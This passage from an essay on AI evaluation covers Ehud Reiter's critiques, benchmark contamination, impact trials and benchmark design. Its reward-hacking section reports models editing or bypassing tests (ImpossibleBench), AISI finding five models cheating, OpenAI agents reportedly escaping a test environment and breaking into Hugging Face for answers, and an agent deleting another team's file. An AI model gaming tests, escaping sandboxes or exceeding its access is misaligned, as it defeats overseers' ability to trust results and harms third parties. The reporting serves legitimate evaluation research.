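By December 2025 Reiter saw a deeper problem in reward hacking, where a model satisfies a scoring rule without doing the task the rule was meant to check. He argued that a machine learning system searches for any way to earn the reward, whether by solving the problem or by cheating. He added that larger and more sophisticated models seemed to cheat more.

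His main evidence was *ImpossibleBench* (2025), in which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed a task had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks.

The 76% figure comes from a version with one wrong expected answer, but Reiter illustrates it with a pair of tests that demand different answers to the same question. On that contradictory version, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks. On short programming puzzles with one wrong answer, it cheated in only 2.9%.

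Zhong and colleagues let the agents see and edit the tests, which the original benchmark does not, so the result does not mean that three-quarters of GPT-5's ordinary SWE-bench passes were fake. When they hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory version also dropped, from 54% to 9%, when the instructions let agents stop and report a faulty task to a human. More capable models generally cheated more, as Reiter says, but the newer Claude models cheated less than an older and weaker one.

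Cheating has continued in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Researchers block websites to prevent search-time contamination, but this would be a weak defence against agents that can break into other systems.

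However, the link between a model's strength and cheating no longer seems to hold for all models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

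GPT-5's 76% and Astra's 0.8% come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. Zhong and colleagues used coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, whereas Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly. For example, it counted an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. But Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash took the same test, and the gap between them shows that a capable model need not cheat often.

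Reiter also blamed incentives. Software companies value tests because tests help them deliver good products, and he had never worked with a developer who would bypass them. AI companies, in his view, treat benchmarks as marketing, since a good score raises their valuation and criticism from "obscure academics" doesn't lower it. OpenAI's audits don't fit this view well, because the company publicly discredited a benchmark it had released and then the replacement it had recommended. But a company loses little by abandoning a test that no longer makes its new models look good.

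### The mathematics counterexample

Reiter's examples of irrelevant benchmarks included mathematics. In March 2025 he wrote that "very few people use LLMs to solve math problems" and found it "somewhat bizarre" to optimise models for something so few people care about. He cited no usage figures.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude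 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that computer checks by an outside mathematician also confirmed the result.

Reiter may still be right about the number of users, since most people who open a chatbot want a letter or a summary. But the number of users is a poor measure of an ability's value, because a single user can do something important with it. His examples were GSM8K and MATH, whose problems have known answers, so a model that did well on them might have been repeating its training data. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, so Claude had no published proof to memorise.

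MMLU, GSM8K and MATH are faulty measurements, and a leaked or saturated test is not good evidence that a model is either strong or weak. Reiter did not conclude that LLMs could not really do mathematics, and anyone who drew that conclusion from his posts would have been badly wrong. In January 2025 he had praised FrontierMath, a set of problems that are very hard even for people, as a benchmark that provides real information about models. But Susan would learn nothing from the proof about which model writes the safest summary of a consultation.

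## Reiter's proposals for sounder evaluation

Reiter would like the field to keep using benchmarks, but alongside user studies, interviews and measurements of real use. His proposals range from habits any student could adopt to trials that need hundreds of participants.

### Protecting test data

In his March 2024 post on contamination, Reiter listed the advice he usually gives his students. If possible, they should use test data that isn't on the internet, such as anonymised confidential records or, for a system that writes sports reports, data from school matches that no journalist has written up. They should also ask the model to reproduce the test data, to see whether it has memorised any. Models can sometimes reproduce data that seemed clean but not data that seemed to have leaked. Students should guard clean test data, which many of the researchers in Balloccu's survey had failed to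 do, and they should admit any doubts about contamination when they publish.

For more detail he recommends *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, by Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023). They suggest uploading test data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. A person can open the archive, but a program that collects web text for training will normally pass over it. They would also refuse to test closed models whose owners don't let users keep their data out of training, and would avoid items whose answers are online, such as a product review that appeared with a star rating.

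Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers want clean test data and won't cheat. Their archive protects against crawlers, which were the main danger in 2023. An agent that can search the web and run code could download the archive and open it with the published password.

Another method is a leaderboard with public questions and hidden answers, but a developer may collect the questions from the web and have someone label them without realising that they belong to a test. Researchers also tend to avoid such leaderboards. Jacovi and colleagues picked five datasets at random and found, on average, 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had cited the dataset but used its development data instead of submitting to the leaderboard.

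### Criteria for benchmarks and suites

In January 2025, Reiter set out six requirements for a good benchmark. Its answers should be correct, its test data should not have leaked, and it should be hard enough to separate good models from each other. It should use modern scoring methods, which rules out BLEU. Other groups should be able to repeat the test and get similar results. The benchmark should also come with an accurate description of what it tests. XSum, for instance, tests whether a model can write the first sentence of a news article, so nobody should present it as a test of summarisation.

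Reiter hoped that none of this was controversial, but some of the requirements take far more work than others. XSum's owners could meet the last one by rewriting a paragraph. Ensuring that a benchmark's answers are correct takes much more work, and the 14 experts who checked MMLU covered well under half of it.

Companies usually report results on a suite of benchmarks, and Reiter had three further requirements for these suites. First, readers should be able to tell exactly which benchmarks a suite contains. When he looked at the suite for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, he couldn't identify some of the tests because they had no links and several benchmarks exist in more than one version. Second, a suite should be diverse, with perhaps one or two benchmarks each for knowledge, reasoning, understanding, writing and dialogue. Third, some of the benchmarks, possibly half, should assess usefulness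 in real applications, such as writing financial reports. Reiter added that this last requirement matters mainly for suites meant to help people choose a model, and that researchers exploring what LLMs can do may not need it.

### Secret test data and replication

Two of the six requirements conflict. The surest way to prevent leaks is to keep the test data secret, but then other researchers can't repeat the test. Secrecy also makes it harder to ensure that the answers are correct. Outsiders found the errors in MMLU, for example, by reading its questions.

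Reiter's solution is to give up public replication and let other sites repeat the benchmark if they agree to keep the data confidential. This would catch buggy scoring code and careless experiments, and a second team that read the items might also notice wrong answers. But the data can leak from every additional site. The plan also depends on goodwill that Reiter doubts exists. In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, he observes that most researchers in language processing now understand what replication means, but in his experience most are hostile to it.

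Testing a closed model also sends the secret questions to the company that owns it. A promise not to train on them helps, but outsiders can't check whether the company keeps it.

Companies that curate private tests have interests of their own. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, warns that these curators often have the leading LLM developers as clients. Some also supply training data. If a curator's expert annotators write training examples for one developer's model and later grade several models, they may prefer the model that has learned their style. This risk of bias is greatest for written text, which graders judge by taste, and much smaller for mathematics problems with one right answer.

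Confidential replication at a second site would be a partial remedy if that site had no business ties to the developers and used its own graders. If it only reused the first curator's scores, it would reproduce any bias in them.

### Impact evaluation

Even a correct, secret and well-replicated benchmark does not show whether a system helps anyone. Reiter therefore wants more impact evaluation, which measures how a system in real use changes outcomes that its users care about. For a system that summarises medical consultations, one such outcome might be the time doctors spend on their notes. Researchers can run a randomised trial, compare results before and after introducing a system, or observe users without intervening. They can also find ways to measure vague qualities. In *More on evaluating impact*, Reiter (2025) praises a group that measured bias in generated texts by how long people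 took to edit it out.

In 2025 Reiter published a systematic survey of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research papers on language processing. Only 0.1% of the papers included an impact evaluation. In a systematic survey, researchers set the rules for finding and selecting papers in advance. Reiter urged others to do the same because hand-picked samples are open to bias and can't be replicated. His strict definition of impact evaluation required a deployed system and a change in a key performance indicator, so it would exclude a month-long study of six drivers who received feedback on their speeding from an experimental app.

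Two other reviews had similar results. Reiter's student Mengxuan Sun reviewed research on language technology in cancer care, including papers from medical journals, and found nothing close to an impact evaluation. Another group placed four of 125 evaluation papers in a "real-world impact" category, though Reiter notes that the group seems to have chosen the papers informally.

These counts cover only published work. People from several companies told Reiter that they measured impact internally but had to keep the results confidential. He also says companies are very reluctant to publish bad news about their own products, so he wants academics to stay involved.

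### The Nature Medicine trial

Reiter's favourite recent example is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues. Its first author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. For the study, three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

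The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

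When the researchers gave the models the scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants in each of the three LLM groups did so in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in 47.0%, according to an earlier version of the study quoted by VentureBeat. The final paper reports the gap in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high as those of the LLM users combined, which is consistent with the percentages.

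| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model names one in conversation with a participant | Relevant conditions per participant response (95% interval for the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Reiter's March 2026 post, *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, presents the average counts in the last column as success rates. A response that names two relevant conditions adds two to the count, so this makes every group look more successful than it was, but the control group does best on either measure.

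The table shows that the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they saw the whole scenario, and that participants often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room. It told the other, the only one to say that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care.

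The LLM groups did not differ significantly from the control group in choosing a course of action, and at most 44.2% of any LLM group chose correctly. For a patient, going to the right place for help probably matters more than naming the illness. The trial is therefore better evidence that these models failed to help than that they did harm.

Tests without human participants did not predict the failure, which is the result most relevant to Reiter's critique. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their results did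 not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

In the University of Oxford (2026) announcement, Adam Mahdi, who jointly supervised the study, says that AI systems for health care need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. The study was still some way from a clinical trial, since the participants were not ill and nobody's health depended on their answers. In his 2026 symposium paper, Reiter presents the study as a good example of impact evaluation, but it does not fully meet his own definition because it measured no outcome of real use. He adds that such studies should ideally involve real patients asking about their own health.

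### Qualitative and safety evaluation

The close reading of 30 conversations is an example of qualitative evaluation, the second kind Reiter wants more of. It means studying a fairly small number of cases in depth to learn how and why something happens. Researchers can analyse errors, run focus groups or interview users and then look for recurring themes. In an October 2024 post, *Qualitative evaluation*, Reiter recounts that medical colleagues had pressed him to do more of this, although he thought his group already did more than most. In the Oxford study, the percentages showed that people did badly with the models, and the conversations suggested what to fix, since a model that asks better questions might get patients to mention the symptoms they left out.

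Safety evaluation, the third kind, looks for the worst a system can do, including when someone attacks it. Reiter gives the example of a medical LLM that produces good output in 99.9% of cases and harmful output in 0.1%, which he considers unacceptable. Random testing could easily miss the problem. If the harmful cases occur independently, a test of 100 cases has a 90% chance of containing none. A tester would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A service that handled a million consultations would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs.

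Testers are more likely to find failures if they look for them deliberately, for instance by attacking the system or trying unusual cases. Reiter expects that they will also have to monitor systems after release, because it is hard to predict where a neural model will fail. His example doesn't establish what failure rate a hospital should accept. To decide that, the hospital would need to know how often doctors make harmful mistakes in the same task.

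In *Future of NLG evaluation* (June 2026), Reiter hopes for good progress on all three kinds by 2030 and wide acceptance by 2035. He is most optimistic about the influence of medicine, whose researchers have started to use language technology and will insist on rigorous tests. He expects most evaluations will still use simpler and cheaper methods.

### How long results last

In a March 2026 post, Reiter argues that the many tables comparing LLMs in his field's papers are usually out of date by the time anyone reads them, because newer models have replaced the ones tested. This argument also applies to the studies he wants. For example, GPT-4o did better than Command R+ in the Oxford study, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 will do better than Command A, the newer model from the same family as Command R+. He estimates that such claims are valid for only a few months. That is long enough to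 help someone choosing a model this week, so his objection applies more to research papers than to up-to-date buying guides.

Numbers from impact studies can go out of date just as fast. In August 2025 Reiter praised *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The measure was the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time without it, minus one, so −50% would mean that AI halved the time.

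The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after the study, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Reiter concluded that neither benchmarks nor users' opinions can replace a proper trial. Becker and colleagues limited the result to this setting and to AI tools from early 2025, and warned that later models might well speed up the same people.

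A second trial, which began in August 2025, suggested that this had happened. METR (2026) reported in February that ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, and that 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the 95% intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. Programmers who let an agent work in the background while they did something else found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

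This is a more serious problem for Reiter's programme than an outdated number, because researchers can repeat an old trial but can't run one without a control group. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, as well as fixed tasks that participants don't choose. It could also assign each programmer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment. That would stop participants from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

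Other evidence is easier to collect but harder to interpret. In July 2026, Kwa (2026) took a report that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 and calculated, on standard economic assumptions, that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Becker and colleagues had avoided such measures because AI can make code longer without making anyone more productive.

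Reiter addresses the problem of outdated results by looking for findings that don't depend on one model. He finds the best score of any model on a task interesting because it shows how close the task is to being solved, and a weakness shared by all the models very interesting because it may reveal a limit of the technology. He argues that qualitative insights stay valid much longer than numbers.

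The two trials partly support him. The finding that people leave out important symptoms should last because it concerns people more than models. Family doctors have told Reiter that getting accurate information from patients is often the hardest part of a diagnosis. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed is also still useful, and METR cites it as a reason to distrust the large gains some programmers now report. But "AI slows down experienced programmers" is also a qualitative statement, and it became doubtful within a year. A weakness that three models shared in 2024 may also disappear in their successors. Qualitative findings seem to last when they describe users or methods, but findings about what models can't do seem to become outdated about as quickly as numerical results.

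Slow publication causes part of the problem. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, from August to October 2024, but the article appeared in 2026. Paying the participants in the final sample £2.25 each cost about £2,900, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time. A developer could run a similar study before releasing a model, so that the results would apply to the model being released.

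### Guiding development and certifying readiness

Sanmi Koyejo, who runs a research group at Stanford University, thinks that critics and defenders of benchmarks often argue past each other. Koyejo's 2026 essay *Compass and certificate* separates two uses of a score. A developer can use it as a compass to see whether a model is improving, while someone outside the company may treat it as a certificate that the model is ready for use. A compass only has to rank models correctly, but a certificate requires the level of the score to be meaningful. By this standard, ImageNet was a good compass because the models kept their order on new test sets, but a poor certificate because accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points.

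The two uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A developer misled by a benchmark may waste a round of training. If a hospital or regulator relies on a misleading score, patients may suffer, although they had no part in choosing the test. A company can try a system on a small scale before adopting it, but a regulator often has to rely on evidence from before release. Developers will also optimise for whatever test the regulator writes into the rules.

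This explains much of the difference between Reiter and Hardt. Hardt defends benchmarks as a way to rank models, while Reiter's Susan needs to know whether a model is safe and useful for summarising consultations. Reiter had made nearly the same distinction when he wrote that real-world grounding matters mainly for suites that help people choose.

But Reiter also doubts that benchmarks are a good compass for developers. A benchmark can rank models reliably on an ability that few users need, and developers who follow it will improve the wrong thing. Koyejo accepts that a faulty benchmark can mislead a whole field, and says that each one must be shown to be trustworthy even for this use. He is more pessimistic about certificates. They exist for medical devices and aircraft, but he thinks we mostly don't yet know how to build them for open-ended AI systems.
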